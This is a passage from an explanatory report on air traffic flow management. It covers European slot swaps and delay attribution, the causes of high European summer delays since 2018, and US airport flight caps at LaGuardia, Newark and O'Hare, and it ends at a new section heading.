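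The Network Manager then checks that neighbouring sectors can take the flights at their new times, and refuses the request if they can't. A similar procedure for airports covers short flights within one centre's airspace or between two neighbouring ones.

Flow managers have other local measures, such as asking flights to stay lower or setting a minimum interval between take-offs from one airport. All of these depend on a good forecast and on someone having time to study the flight list. They don't cap the traffic, because a flight that files its plan after the flow manager has chosen which flights to restrict goes through without delay. For a sector that will be too busy all afternoon, an ordinary regulation is more dependable.

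### Swapping slots

Airlines can move delay between their flights by exchanging slots. Suppose an airline has one flight due in the sector at 10:04 with a 10:20 slot, and another due at 10:00 with a 10:10 slot. If many passengers on the first flight have connections, the airline can swap the two slots. The first flight's delay drops from 16 minutes to 6, and the second's rises from 10 to 20. The total stays at 26 minutes, but fewer people may miss a connection.

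Two flights can swap take-off slots only if both already have calculated take-off times (CTOTs) and the same regulation is the most penalising one for each. The Network Manager normally allows up to three swaps per flight and refuses a swap that would cause trouble elsewhere, unless every centre affected accepts it. Different airlines can swap slots if they have a formal agreement, although the Network Manager's staff don't check that one exists.

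*Air traffic flow management slot swapping* (2014), published by the EU's air traffic research partnership, the SESAR Joint Undertaking, reported 100 to 200 swaps a day in Europe and acknowledged that airlines found it hard to see which of their flights would benefit. The European ATM Master Plan lists a tool to help airlines find flights to swap, and records the improved swapping system as complete at the end of 2021. The plan also foresaw letting an airline reuse a cancelled flight's slot, as US airlines can.

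### Charging the delay to a place and a cause

The delay charged to a regulation is the CTOT minus the take-off time in the flight's latest plan. For the example flight, that is 16 minutes. If the airline reports that loading will take ten minutes longer and the flight still uses its 09:40 slot, the recorded delay falls to 6 minutes. If the aircraft's next flight also leaves late and the airline updates its plan, that knock-on delay doesn't count against the regulation. A CTOT extension doesn't count against the centre that asked for the regulation either.

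When several regulations apply to a flight, the whole delay is charged to the most penalising one. For the flight with delays of 16 and 35 minutes, the second sector is charged with 35 minutes and the first with none. If the second sector had enough controllers to lift its limit, the flight would still wait 16 minutes for the first, so only 19 minutes would be saved. The statistics therefore overstate how much delay an improvement at the worst bottleneck would save, and they don't show the next bottleneck.

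Each regulation also carries one of 14 reasons. The ones that matter most for control centres are:

| Recorded reason | When it applies |
|---|---|
| ATC capacity | Traffic is above the capacity the centre had planned, or too complex for it |
| ATC staffing | An unplanned shortage of staff cuts the planned capacity |
| ATC industrial action | A strike by air traffic staff cuts capacity |
| Weather | Storms, wind, fog or snow cut capacity |
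| Airspace management | Small-scale military activity closes airspace or routes |
| Other | Nothing else fits, for example volcanic ash |

Whether a delay is recorded under capacity or staffing depends on when the centre knew about the staff shortage. The Network Manager treats the centre's plan as final at 16:00 UTC on the day before. Suppose a centre planned to open six sectors but can open only five because two controllers call in sick on the morning of the flights. The resulting delay is recorded under staffing. If the centre had known about the shortage a week earlier, it would have planned for five sectors, and the delay would be recorded under capacity.

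A centre that has been short of controllers for years can therefore report very little staffing delay. An airline may reasonably object that "capacity" sounds like a limit of the airspace, when the provider could have trained more controllers. The provider can reply that it published its plan in advance and that the airlines scheduled more flights than the plan could handle.

Delays that are only partly due to weather are also probably attributed to it entirely, because a regulation lists only one reason. For example, a thunderstorm may reduce a sector from 40 flights an hour to 30, when the centre might have recovered some of that capacity by splitting the sector if it had a spare team. The reason can also change during the regulation, and the statistics use only the last one entered. If a storm passes after three hours and the flow manager keeps the limit for another three because too few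 controllers are available, all six hours can be recorded as weather or as staffing, depending on whether anyone updates the entry.

Strikes affect centres that are not on strike, because airlines route flights around the closed airspace and a neighbouring centre may have to restrict the extra traffic. The manual suggests recording the resulting delay as "other", with a remark naming the centre that caused it. But traffic above the planned capacity also fits the definition of a capacity delay, and if the delay were recorded that way, the record would not show the strike.

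The location of a regulation can also be misleading. Some regulations limit a block of airspace to protect an airport inside it, so the Network Manager counts their delay as airport delay. This makes sense, but the split between airport and en route delay then depends on how staff defined the regulation in the database.

The local flow manager makes the final decision on the reason. The Network Manager must offer "strong guidance" to keep the entries consistent, but it can't overrule the flow manager. The flow manager is usually best placed to know what went wrong, but also works for the provider whose record is affected, and the EU's tightening delay targets make that record matter more. The breakdown by cause of Europe's high summer delays since 2018 is therefore less reliable than the total, and the staffing figure on its own will understate how much of the delay came from a lack of controllers.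 This doesn't show that flow managers choose reasons dishonestly.

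## Why have European summer delays been so high since 2018?

In 2017 the average flight in European airspace waited 0.88 minutes on the ground because of limits on en route sectors. In 2018 it waited 1.74 minutes, and apart from two pandemic years the yearly average stayed above 1.5 through 2025. Traffic growth alone can't explain this, because controllers handled 4.3 per cent fewer flights in 2024 than in 2019, yet en route delay per flight was 36 per cent higher. Most of the delay came from a few control centres that could not open enough sectors in summer. Storms and displaced traffic made it worse.

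### The delay since 2017

The figures to 2024 come from the *Performance Review Report* (2025) by the Performance Review Commission, an independent body that reviews providers for EUROCONTROL. The 2025 figure comes from EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026).

| Year | En route delay per flight (min) | EU target (min) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 2018 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| 2019 | 1.57 | 0.5 |
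| 2020 | 0.33 | – |
| 2021 | 0.29 | – |
| 2022 | 1.74 | – |
| 2023 | 1.80 | 0.5 |
| 2024 | 2.13 | 0.5 |
| 2025 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The Commission gives no targets for 2020 to 2022. The comparison is inexact because the targets apply to the EU, Switzerland and Norway, while the delay figures up to 2024 cover a larger area. But the gap between delays and targets is too wide for this to matter much.

Delays per flight are much longer in summer than the yearly averages suggest. Including delays from airport regulations, they averaged 3.7 minutes in June to August 2022 and 3.8 in the same months of 2023, according to Commersant's *2,989,583 flights operated in the European network in June-August 2022*. CANSO's *Summer 2025*, a statement from the providers' trade association, gives summer averages of 5.4 minutes for 2024 and 3.9 for 2025. Fink's *Eurocontrol meldet Rekordsommer mit weniger Verspätungen*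 (2026) reports a further fall to 3.3 minutes in 2026, of which 2.6 were en route.

The Commission also breaks down the yearly figure by recorded cause, in minutes per flight. The 2019 column is calculated from the changes the Commission lists, and the totals are slightly off because of rounding.

| Recorded cause | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ATC capacity | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Weather | 0.33 | 0.77 |
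| ATC staffing | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Strikes and equipment failures | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Everything else | 0.06 | 0.18 |

By recorded cause, weather accounts for nearly four fifths of the increase in delay since 2019, and staffing delay fell. But flow managers record only one reason per regulation, and in trials that ended in 2022, providers reported that staffing had been a factor in more than 80 per cent of the delay they had attributed to capacity or weather. If the same was true in 2024, a lack of controllers played some part in nearly three quarters of all en route delay. More controllers would not necessarily have prevented all of that delay, since thunderstorms also reduce the capacity of a fully staffed centre.

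### What the 2.13 minutes measure

The average delay per flight in 2024 was the worst since 2001. This average covers only the time that airspace regulations hold flights on the ground, though the Commission's chairman calls it "ATM-related" delay. The Commission divides the total, 22.4 million minutes in 2024, by all 10.5 million controlled flights, including those with no delay. The total includes delay caused by weather and strikes, but leaves out airport regulations, circling, taxiway queues and the late departure of the aircraft's next flight.

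Only 12.6 per cent of flights had any en route delay, and these waited about 17 minutes on average. 4.8 per cent of flights waited more than 15 minutes. The average departure delay from all causes was 17.7 minutes per flight, so most of the lateness passengers noticed had other causes, although some of it was knock-on delay from earlier flights that a regulation had held.

To estimate the cost, the Commission multiplies the minutes of delay by €127, an inflation-adjusted average from a University of Westminster study. That gives €2.8 billion for airlines and other operators, about 30 per cent of what Europe spent on en route control that year. The estimate is rough because it uses the same rate for a flight full of connecting passengers as for a nearly empty one.

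### Too few sectors open

Five of the 65 control centres produced 45.5 per cent of the 2024 delay while handling 10.6 per cent of the flight hours. Karlsruhe produced 13.1 per cent of the delay, Budapest 12.9, Marseille 7.0, Zagreb 6.5 and Reims 6.0.

A centre that is short of controllers has to keep some sectors merged, which lowers the traffic it can accept and leads to regulations. In the earlier example, two sectors could take up to 80 flights an hour with two teams and 45 with one. Suppose 60 flights an hour are due and one team is missing for three hours:

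- The queue grows by 15 flights an hour, to 45.
- When the second team arrives, the queue shrinks by 20 an hour and takes another two and a quarter hours to clear.
- The flights wait about 7,090 minutes in total, which costs their operators about €900,000 at the Commission's rate.

With 50 flights an hour due, the same gap in the roster would cause only 1,575 minutes of delay, so a fifth more traffic produces four and a half times as much delay. This is why a modest rise in traffic can sharply increase delay at a centre. In 2024 Zagreb had 13 per cent more flights than in 2023 but opened its sectors for only 1 per cent more hours, and it caused almost four times as much delay.

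The Commission measures how much a centre opened in sector hours, where one sector open for one hour counts as one. It compares six persistent bottlenecks in 2024 with an earlier year, which differs from centre to centre:

| Centre | Compared with | Traffic | Sector hours | En route delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 2017 | down less than 1% | −17% | +70% |
| Budapest | 2018 | +23% | −14% | +726% |
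| Reims | 2017 | +11% | −6% | +422% |
| Paris | 2017 | −5% | −29% | +418% |
| Athens and Makedonia | 2022 | +20% | +3% | +661% |
| Marseille | 2019 | +3% | +11% | −27% |

Paris is the clearest case. It had fewer flights than in 2017 but five times the delay, because it opened its sectors for far fewer hours. Marseille opened its sectors for more hours and its delay fell, though it was still the third-worst centre in Europe. Budapest is harder to judge because it raised the declared capacity of some sectors, which should reduce the hours it needs, and recorded about a third of its delay under "other" causes and special events.

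### Where the shortage came from

En route delay began to rise in 2014, before the jump in 2018. The Commission blames reduced recruitment, poor use of available controllers and postponed projects, all of which saved some providers money. Over the same period, flight hours grew while total en route costs stayed fairly steady in real terms.

Training a controller usually takes several years, including time spent learning the particular sectors the trainee will work. A provider that cuts its intake of trainees therefore saves money immediately but runs short of staff years later, when it can't quickly hire replacements or borrow controllers from a quieter centre. Rostering can also leave a centre with too few controllers on shift when traffic arrives, even if it employs enough overall.

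The pandemic probably prolonged the shortage, but it can't have started it, since delay had already doubled by 2018. The charges airlines pay for en route control fell from €7.8 billion in 2019 to €3.2 billion in 2020, and were only €4.1 billion in 2021. The shortage caused little delay while there were so few flights, but delays returned in 2022, when traffic recovered faster than providers could scale up.

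War also moved traffic to centres that had not staffed for it. The closure of Ukrainian airspace sent flights through south-eastern Europe, and Belgrade handled 29 per cent more traffic in 2024 than in 2019. In 2026 the war in the Middle East shifted traffic again. Boursorama's *Trafic aérien record en Europe cet été, particulièrement dans les Balkans* (2026) reports less traffic in Hungary, Bulgaria, Romania and Türkiye and much more in Greece, Croatia and Albania.

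The yearly capacity plans should have prevented much of this, but the Commission found that since 2014 the combined plans had never included enough capacity to meet the required level of service, either in the year they were published or in later years. In most years delay also exceeded the forecast, which suggests that some providers didn't deliver even the capacity they had planned. For 2024, the Network Manager named French, Spanish, Italian and Hungarian centres that fell short.

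The forecasts have varied widely. The 2024 edition of the plan forecast 1.12 minutes of en route delay per flight in 2025, and the March 2025 edition forecast 2.69, but the actual figure was 1.7.

### Flying around the bottlenecks

Since the summers of 2018 and 2019, the Network Manager has also agreed network-wide measures that send some flights around the worst bottlenecks or keep them at lower altitudes. For instance, a flight that stays below Karlsruhe's upper airspace frees a place there, but it burns more fuel and takes up a place in a lower sector, which needs a controller with time to spare.

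These measures reduce the headline delay partly by causing other problems that the figure leaves out. A flight that takes a longer route to avoid a regulation adds nothing to the 2.13 minutes, even if its passengers arrive later and its airline pays for extra fuel.

The best available measure of the extra distance is how much further aircraft fly than the shortest path between two points. It rose from 2.88 per cent in 2019 to 3.16 per cent in 2024, an increase of about 3 kilometres on a 1,000-kilometre flight. The Commission estimates that the war in Ukraine added 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, enough to account for most or all of the increase. Routes get longer on days with heavy delay, but that could be because aircraft are avoiding the same storms that cut capacity. The measure also ignores altitude, so it doesn't include the effect of keeping flights low.

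The benefits are easier to find, though they rest on EUROCONTROL's own estimates. EUROCONTROL (2026) claims that direct interventions by the Network Manager's staff removed 13.5 per cent of en route delay in December 2025. By early August 2026, EUROCONTROL (2026) credited new procedures for handling capacity shortages and bad weather with saving 2.02 million minutes of delay. That would be a large saving, since all flow delay from June to August came to about 10.9 million minutes. But the figure depends on how EUROCONTROL models what flights would have done without the new procedures.

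### Who gets the blame

Airlines blame air navigation service providers, especially those in France and Germany. AVweb's *European Air Traffic Delays Rise, Cost Billions* reports an estimate that flow delays cost airlines and passengers €16.1 billion between 2015 and October 2025, and that shortages of capacity and staff caused more than 70 per cent of that cost. Flights grew by only 6.7 per cent up to October 2024, while delay more than doubled.

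The Commission's data support the main complaint, since French and German providers produced 39 per cent of en route delay in 2024. But these providers also handle a lot of traffic. Budapest caused the most delay per flight of the five centres, at 2.7 minutes, compared with 1.6 at Karlsruhe and 1.3 at Marseille.

Strikes explain less of the delay than their publicity suggests. They caused about 3 million minutes of delay in spring 2023, mainly in France. The worst day of summer 2025 was 3 July, a French strike day with more than 300,000 minutes of delay, according to EUROCONTROL's *Special #FlashBriefing* (2025). But in summer 2026 strikes accounted for 1 per cent of en route delay.

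Providers argue that the EU's cost targets keep them from investing in capacity. CANSO's *New EU report highlights need for greater investment in Europe’s air traffic* asks for more realistic targets. It puts the average en route unit cost in 2024 at €46.62, against a target of €49.48. In the worst year for delay in decades, providers as a group therefore spent about 6 per cent less per unit of traffic than the target allowed. The targets can't be the whole explanation, but they may have done more harm earlier, since growing traffic lowers the unit cost without budget cuts and the hiring decisions that mattered were made years before.

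Controllers' unions have long argued that providers employ too few people, and the sector hours at Karlsruhe, where the Commission confirms that staffing is lower than in 2017, support that argument. The Commission also criticises how providers use the staff they have. That criticism is more awkward for both providers and unions, because they usually negotiate rosters together.

Some providers point to causes outside their control. Dnews' *Χάος με τις καθυστερήσεις στα αεροδρόμια* (2026) reports the Greek aviation authority's response to criticism that summer. According to the authority, delay at the Athens and Makedonia centre rose from 1.62 minutes per flight in June 2025 to 2.26 in June 2026, but only from 0.85 to 0.97 when weather and other external causes were excluded. If the authority classified the causes correctly, most of the increase was external. The remaining delay still rose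 by 14 per cent, and in 2024 the centre had attributed more than four fifths of its delay to staffing.

### The summers of 2025 and 2026

In summer 2025, traffic rose by 3 per cent but flow delay fell by 27 per cent, although the Commission had warned in March that delays might get even worse that year. Days with more than 200,000 minutes of delay dropped from 33 to 15.

CANSO attributes much of the improvement to its members' better rosters and sector openings. By its figures, capacity delay fell from 1.9 to 1.4 minutes per flight and staffing delay from 0.6 to 0.4, together 0.7 of the 1.5 minutes saved. Milder weather was responsible for much of the rest. Airline Economics' *European air traffic grew 3.3% in summer 2025 with fewer delays* (2025) reports that weather delay fell by 41 per cent, capacity delay by 29 per cent and staffing delay by 21 per cent.

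The gains were uneven. NAV Portugal (2025) cut its en route delay by 71 per cent, to 0.07 minutes per flight, while its traffic grew by 6.5 per cent. Delay for regional airlines fell by only 3 per cent, according to *EU adopts Network Performance Plan 2025–2029* (2025), a statement from their association, ERA.

Traffic reached a record 35,959 flights a day in summer 2026, 2.4 per cent more than the year before, and flow delay fell by another 17 per cent. Capacity and staffing shortages caused 49 per cent of the en route delay and storms caused 43 per cent. Delay at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre more than halved between May and September, with traffic almost unchanged (Orban, 2026, *EUROCONTROL’s Maastricht centre more than halves summer air traffic delays*).

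France still produced 32 per cent of Europe's en route delay in the year to early August, although its delay over the first eight months was down 29 per cent on 2025. In June, EUROCONTROL (2026) attributed the delay at Reims, Marseille and Brest to capacity, staff shortages and the move to a new system called 4-FLIGHT. Heavy traffic doesn't have to cause heavy delay. CANSO's *Busiest summer since 2019 in UK* (2026) reports that NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, handled 23.4 per cent of Europe's flights in July but caused 3.5 per cent of the delay.

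By August, 59 of the network's 68 centres were delivering the capacity they had agreed to, and only two were clearly falling short. Delay remained high partly because the agreed capacity was too low. The March 2025 plan assumed that centres would deliver it and still forecast about 2 minutes of en route delay per flight for 2026, nearly three times the EU target of 0.7.

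## When are flights capped months ahead instead of delayed on the day?

Ground delay programs and European regulations delay flights that airlines have already scheduled. If the schedule exceeds an airport's capacity every day for months, passengers will wait every day, so it may make more sense to keep airlines from scheduling some of the flights. In the United States, the FAA does this with airport slots and with orders that limit an airport's flights for a season or longer. A cap prevents delays that are nearly certain, but it also blocks flights on days when the airport could have handled them, and someone has to decide which airlines give up flights.

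### Why the last few flights cause so much delay

Suppose an airport can land one aircraft every 90 seconds, or 40 an hour, and flights arrive at random times. Queueing theory gives the average wait:

average wait = (time per landing / 2) × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the airport's capacity in use.

| Flights an hour | Share of capacity | Average wait (min) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0.75 |
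| 30 | 75% | 2.25 |
| 36 | 90% | 6.75 |
| 38 | 95% | 14.25 |

Ten extra flights an hour add a minute and a half to the average wait when the airport is half full, but two extra flights an hour add seven and a half minutes when it is 90 per cent full. A nearly full airport has few spare landing times, so a queue takes longer to clear and delays more of the flights behind it. These figures are long-run averages that assume random arrivals. Real arrivals are not random, and a queue that starts from nothing each morning takes hours to get that long. At or above the airport's capacity of 40 flights an hour, the queue tends to keep growing for as long as the schedule stays that full.

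Airlines have little reason to stop short of that point. If one airline adds a flight an hour to a schedule of 36 an hour, the average wait rises from 6.75 to 9.25 minutes. Total delay rises by 99 minutes an hour, of which the new flight bears about 9 and the other flights about 90. An airline that operates few of those other flights therefore bears little of the delay it adds.

In the 2008 *Congestion Management Rule for LaGuardia Airport*, the FAA planned to cut the limit at the New York airport from 75 scheduled flights an hour to 71. It estimated that this cut of about 5 per cent would reduce modelled delay by 41 per cent. The formula above gives nearly the same result for an airport that can handle 82 take-offs and landings an hour.

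### Slots and schedule reviews

Airport slots are permissions to schedule flights at a congested airport. Airlines get them months ahead, but the arrival slots in a ground delay program apply only to that day. According to The Points Guy's *1 in 3 SFO flights arrived late in June*, the American airports with strict slot rules are LaGuardia, New York's JFK and Washington's Reagan National.

Airlines usually keep the slots they already have. At LaGuardia, an airline loses a slot if it uses it less than 80 per cent of the time over two months, according to PolicyRisk's *LaGuardia Flight Caps Extended Again Until 2028*. Under this use-or-lose rule, an airline with a daily slot can skip about 12 days in 60. Under its older rules, the FAA didn't treat slots as the airlines' property, but let airlines buy, sell and lease them.

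At Chicago O'Hare, Newark, Los Angeles and San Francisco, the FAA instead reviews airlines' planned schedules and asks them to move or drop flights if there are too many. Airlines don't hold slots or have to meet a minimum-use requirement, but a flight that operated as approved gets priority in the same season the next year. The system depends on airlines agreeing to the changes. If they don't, a 2003 law lets the government call them to a meeting about reducing their schedules, after which the FAA can impose a limit.

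Voluntary cuts have a poor record. In early 2004 American and United, the two largest airlines at O'Hare, agreed to cut 5 per cent of their flights during certain hours. Delays continued, and the FAA ordered a further 2.5 per cent cut later that year.

### LaGuardia in 2000

The FAA's High Density Rule of 1968 limited the number of flights in each hour or half-hour at five congested airports, including LaGuardia, and airlines needed a slot for each take-off or landing. Critics say such limits keep new airlines out and leave small cities without flights.

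In April 2000 Congress passed a law, known as AIR-21, that exempted two groups from the limits at LaGuardia. One was flights to small airports in aircraft with fewer than 71 seats. The other was airlines with few or no slots there, which could have up to 20 in total. An airline got the exemption automatically if it certified that it met the conditions. The law set no overall limit on the number of exempt flights.

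Airlines requested more than 600 new flights a day. The FAA's notice in the Federal Register (2000), the government's official daily journal, shows how quickly the schedule filled up:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled flights a day | 1,064 (April 2000) | 1,344 (1 November 2000) |
| Delayed flights in September | 3,108 (1999) | more than 9,000 (2000) |
| Share of all US flight delays in September | 12% (1999) | 25% (2000) |

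Scheduled flights rose by 26 per cent and delayed flights roughly tripled, though the two comparisons cover different periods. The average delay in September 2000 was 43 minutes, and up to 600 flights a day were late even in good weather. Some flights waited longer on the ground than they were due to spend in the air. Airlines routinely cancelled afternoon and evening flights because their aircraft were in the wrong places. The new flights were disrupted too, so the exemptions were failing even the small cities Congress had wanted to help.

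The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs the airport, first asked airlines for 45 days' notice of new flights, then asked them to avoid the busiest hours. Neither request worked, and on 19 September it announced a temporary moratorium on new flights. It then proposed a limit of 75 scheduled flights an hour. Another six places an hour were reserved for private, charter and military flights. The FAA reviewed the figure of 75 and concluded that the airport could handle it, "at least in good weather conditions", so the limit didn't remove delays on cloudy days.

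Flights with ordinary slots got the 75 hourly places first. That left room for 159 exempt flights a day between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., mostly outside the busiest hours. There was room for 26 exempt flights in the hour from 9 p.m. but only 2 in the hour from 5 p.m.

The FAA distributed the 159 places by lottery on 4 December. It had first proposed letting the regional partners of the big airlines enter separately, which would have meant eight entrants for the small-city flights instead of four. Most of those who commented on this point objected that the airlines already dominating LaGuardia would get several chances each, and the FAA changed the rule (Federal Register, 2000). Small-city flights got 79 of the places (FAA, 2005), which leaves 80 for new airlines. FlightGlobal reported that the lottery replaced over 200 peak-hour exemptions and that most of the affected airlines opposed it.

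The new limit took effect on 31 January 2001 and was due to end that September, once the FAA had a permanent policy. The FAA instead extended the lottery allocation to October 2004 while it considered alternatives. According to AIN, one was a charge of $350 to $700 for each peak-hour take-off or landing by an airliner or private aircraft. A $700 charge would have been $14 a seat on a 50-seat jet but less than $4 a seat on a 180-seat jet, so it would have fallen most heavily on the small-city flights that AIR-21 was meant to encourage.

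The High Density Rule was due to end at LaGuardia in January 2007, so the government asked researchers what should replace it. A NEXTOR project, whose members included the economist Paul Milgrom and Amedeo Odoni of MIT, concentrated on market mechanisms. The 2008 rule, which adopted part of this approach, would have left most slots with the airlines that held them and auctioned a few each year. The auctions never took place, and the FAA has kept extending a temporary order it introduced in 2007.

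### When controllers are the limit

LaGuardia's cap keeps its runways from being overloaded, but the FAA can also cut schedules in advance when it is short of controllers. The broadest example came during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, when controllers worked without pay from 3 October to 12 November.

The FAA saw signs of strain at 40 busy airports. Delays were rising, and voluntary safety reports showed that people using the system were worried about it. Under the FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025), airlines had to cut their scheduled domestic flights at each of the 40 airports in steps, up to 10 per cent. The FAA relaxed the cuts before they reached that level:

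| From | First order | Cut that applied |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November | 4% | 4% |
| 11 November | 6% | 6% |
| 13 November | 8% | 6% |
| 14 November | 10% | 6% |
| 15 November | 10% | 3% |
| 17 November | 10% | none |

For an airline with 200 daily domestic flights at one of the airports, the required cut rose from 8 flights to 12, then fell to 6. The airline chose which flights to cancel, but it had to spread the cuts across the day. No operator's flights could fall by more than 15 per cent, which kept regional partners from taking most of the cuts. The airline faced a fine of up to $75,000 for each flight over the limit. The order also suspended the use-or-lose rule for the cancelled flights, because airlines would otherwise have had to choose between breaking the order and losing their slots.

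The order also covered staffing triggers, which are reports from a control facility that it has too few controllers for the traffic it expects. The Command Center may have to restrict flights as a result. When a trigger occurred at one of the 40 airports, the Command Center could run two airspace flow programs at once, one for airlines and one for private flights. Short-staffed facilities could also stop providing services such as practice approaches.

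The cap was set much more crudely than a declared sector capacity. It cut flights by the same percentage at every airport, whether the airport had a full shift or was missing several controllers, whereas triggers and same-day delays depend on each day's staffing. The FAA didn't explain in its orders how it had arrived at 10 per cent, or how many missing controllers a given cut would make up for.

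But passengers learned of most cancellations days ahead instead of at the gate. The first order required airlines to plan cuts seven days in advance, and the FAA's *Cancellation and Replacement of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025) reduced that to four.

The FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025) attributes the end of the cuts to staffing, which had begun returning to normal before the 10 per cent step. The FAA had found a correlation between staffing and strain on the system. The shutdown ended on 12 November, while the cuts were changing, so these dates don't show how much the cap itself reduced the strain.

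### Newark

In spring 2025, Newark's radar and radio equipment failed, controllers were in short supply and a runway was under construction. In June the FAA limited the airport to 68 scheduled flights an hour. Under the FAA's *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport* (2025), the limit rose to 72 an hour from 26 October 2025, split evenly between arrivals and departures, and the order was to run for another year.

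Punctuality improved a good deal. Transportation Today's *Newark Liberty International top northeast airport for on-time flights* reports that United, the largest airline there, had its best on-time rate ever in April and May. But the FAA had also added staff and improved its equipment, so the cap doesn't explain all of the improvement. The FAA also restored some flights as conditions improved, raising the cap from 68 to 72, which is perhaps better evidence that the approach works.

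### O'Hare in summer 2026

Airlines planned up to 3,080 flights a day at O'Hare for summer 2026, about 15 per cent more than the 2025 peak, partly because American and United were competing for more gates. The airport allots gates according to how many flights an airline operates, as CBS News' *FAA orders Chicago O'Hare International Airport to cut over 300 planned flights* (2026) explains. Meanwhile, construction had closed taxiways, and the FAA concluded that aircraft movements on the ground, not the runways, limited how many flights the airport could take.

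Press reports have given the cap as both 2,708 and 2,798 flights a day. The Federal Register's *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (2026) gives 2,708, counting take-offs and landings between 6 a.m. and midnight. The FAA reached that number in stages:

| Flights a day | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| 2,800 | The FAA's first proposal, on 3 March |
| 2,608 | Its second proposal, on 18 March, which it equated with the 2025 peak |
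| 2,680 | The 2025 peak according to another part of the same order |
| 2,708 | The final cap |

The FAA wanted delays no worse than in 2025, so it started from that year's traffic. It then allowed about 100 more flights than in its second proposal because the city had shown that some construction would be less disruptive. The cap is 12 per cent below the planned peak, although the press usually calls it a 10 per cent cut.

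The limit also varies by half-hour, from 30 flights to 84. An even spread would be about 75. The quiet periods let controllers change runway direction, allow for staffing needs, and give the airport time to clear any queue.

The FAA considered leaving O'Hare's schedule alone and using ordinary traffic management every day. It rejected this because it thought the approach was unsustainable over a whole summer and because controllers would have had to delay flights without considering the effect on competition between airlines. San Francisco in 2026 gives some idea of how this might have worked. Runway work and a new FAA restriction on side-by-side landings cut the airport's landing rate, and the FAA handled the excess with delay programs. In June, one arrival in three was at least 15 minutes late. The comparison is loose, because San Francisco lost capacity after airlines had set their schedules,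 whereas O'Hare's problem was visible months ahead.

An amendment by the FAA (2026) moved the cap's start from 17 May to 2 June because airlines had already assigned crews. Between June and August O'Hare handled 245,719 flights, about 6 per cent more than in summer 2025, and a record 25 million passengers, up 2.7 per cent, according to CBS News' *Chicago O'Hare Airport breaks summer passenger record* (2026). That averages 2,671 flights a day, although the count probably includes flights that the cap didn't cover, such as those at night. The cap therefore stopped most, but not all, of the planned growth.

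Traffic figures can't show whether the cap limited delay, as intended. Any comparison of delays also depends on which on-time rate is used for summer 2025. The FAA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Takes Action to Prevent Endless Delays* (2026), described less than 60 per cent of flights that summer as on time, but the order gives a rate of about 75 per cent. The lower figure seems to count a flight with any delay as late, since the order also lists 56 per cent of departures and 58 per cent of arrivals as having no delay. Comparing that figure with a 2026 rate calculated the usual way will show an improvement even if nothing changed.

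Under the cap, United removed more than 9,000 summer departures, or 7.6 per cent, according to CAPA's *United Airlines suspends launch plans for 10 Chicago O'Hare services*. Several of the routes whose launch it delayed were to small cities such as Champaign and Marquette.

### The case against caps

When the FAA caps flights at an airport, it normally divides them among airlines according to their past schedules, which favours the airlines already there. At O'Hare it used each airline's share of the approved summer 2025 schedule. United objected that this ignored a reallocation of gates in October 2025. Spirit, a low-cost airline that had already halved its flights there since 2024, wanted the two largest airlines to take the cuts.

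The FAA's reply to United is convincing but incomplete. If the FAA based cuts on the schedules airlines had just announced, an airline expecting a cap would announce more flights than it wanted and then bargain down. The old ground delay software similarly rewarded airlines for hiding cancellations. Past schedules are harder to inflate, but using them leaves no room for an airline that wasn't flying there last year. A lottery or an auction could give newcomers a chance without rewarding inflated schedules, although most of the airlines affected by the LaGuardia lottery disliked it.

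Airlines can also hold on to slots they don't need. The use-or-lose rule is meant to prevent this, but it also leads airlines to fly half-empty aircraft just to keep their slots, which adds traffic when controllers are scarce. The FAA has therefore let airlines in New York temporarily hand back some slots without losing them. View from the Wing's *FAA Lets Airlines Keep New York Airport Slots Without Flying*, a critical blog post, argues that this protects incumbents from competition. If controllers can't handle the traffic, the slots need to stay empty, and giving them to another airline would defeat the purpose of the relief. But the post also points out that the FAA may reassign returned flights at Newark, though not at JFK or LaGuardia. When the FAA reassigns them, traffic doesn't fall, so the relief is hard to justify as a way of protecting controllers.

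A cap could also raise fares, since airlines can charge more when seats are scarce. When a member of the public asked whether the O'Hare cap would raise ticket prices, the FAA answered that it shared the goal of accessible fares and that the cap was temporary, but gave no estimate. Delays also make passengers lose time and miss connections, so a small rise in fares could be worth it. Without figures for both fares and delays, neither side can show that passengers gain or lose overall.

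The critics' strongest evidence is how long some caps last. LaGuardia's limit of 75 flights an hour was supposed to last less than eight months. It dropped to 71 in 2009, and the FAA has now extended it to 2028. The FAA (2026) justifies the extension by saying that its reasons "have not changed appreciably", because runway capacity is still limited and demand is still high. That is probably true, but the extension also means that the airlines holding most of the slots face little threat from newcomers.

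In April 2026 the FAA expected construction at O'Hare to progress enough that a cap would probably not be needed after October. On 10 July it extended the cap to 30 October 2027 because it expected the work to continue through the following summer. Durbin and Duckworth (2026), the senators for Illinois, replied in a letter to the government that, according to the city, all taxiways and runways would be open by 1 November 2026, and asked what data the FAA had used. American called the extension prudent, according to CAPA's *United Airlines delays launch of Chicago O'Hare-Marquette service*, and United cautiously welcomed it. These two airlines hold most of the flights, so their support is weak evidence that a cap serves passengers. United now expects the cap to last beyond 2027, since the airport's expansion will close taxiways at various times until 2034.

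Other caps have ended on time or soon after their cause did. The 2025 shutdown order lasted ten days, and an earlier set of limits at O'Hare expired in 2008, shortly before a new runway opened. Both had causes that could be expected to end, whereas the cause at LaGuardia is permanent unless airlines want fewer flights there or the airport gains runway capacity.

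## What pushes providers to declare more or less capacity than controllers can handle?

The FAA doesn't operate the flights it capped at O'Hare, and the airlines had to accept its limit. In European en route airspace, regulators judge providers on the delay and cost that result from the sector capacities they declare. A provider can cut delay without adding controllers by declaring a higher capacity, even though the team can't handle any more traffic. It can also declare a lower capacity to protect its staff, which makes airlines wait longer.

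### The European performance scheme

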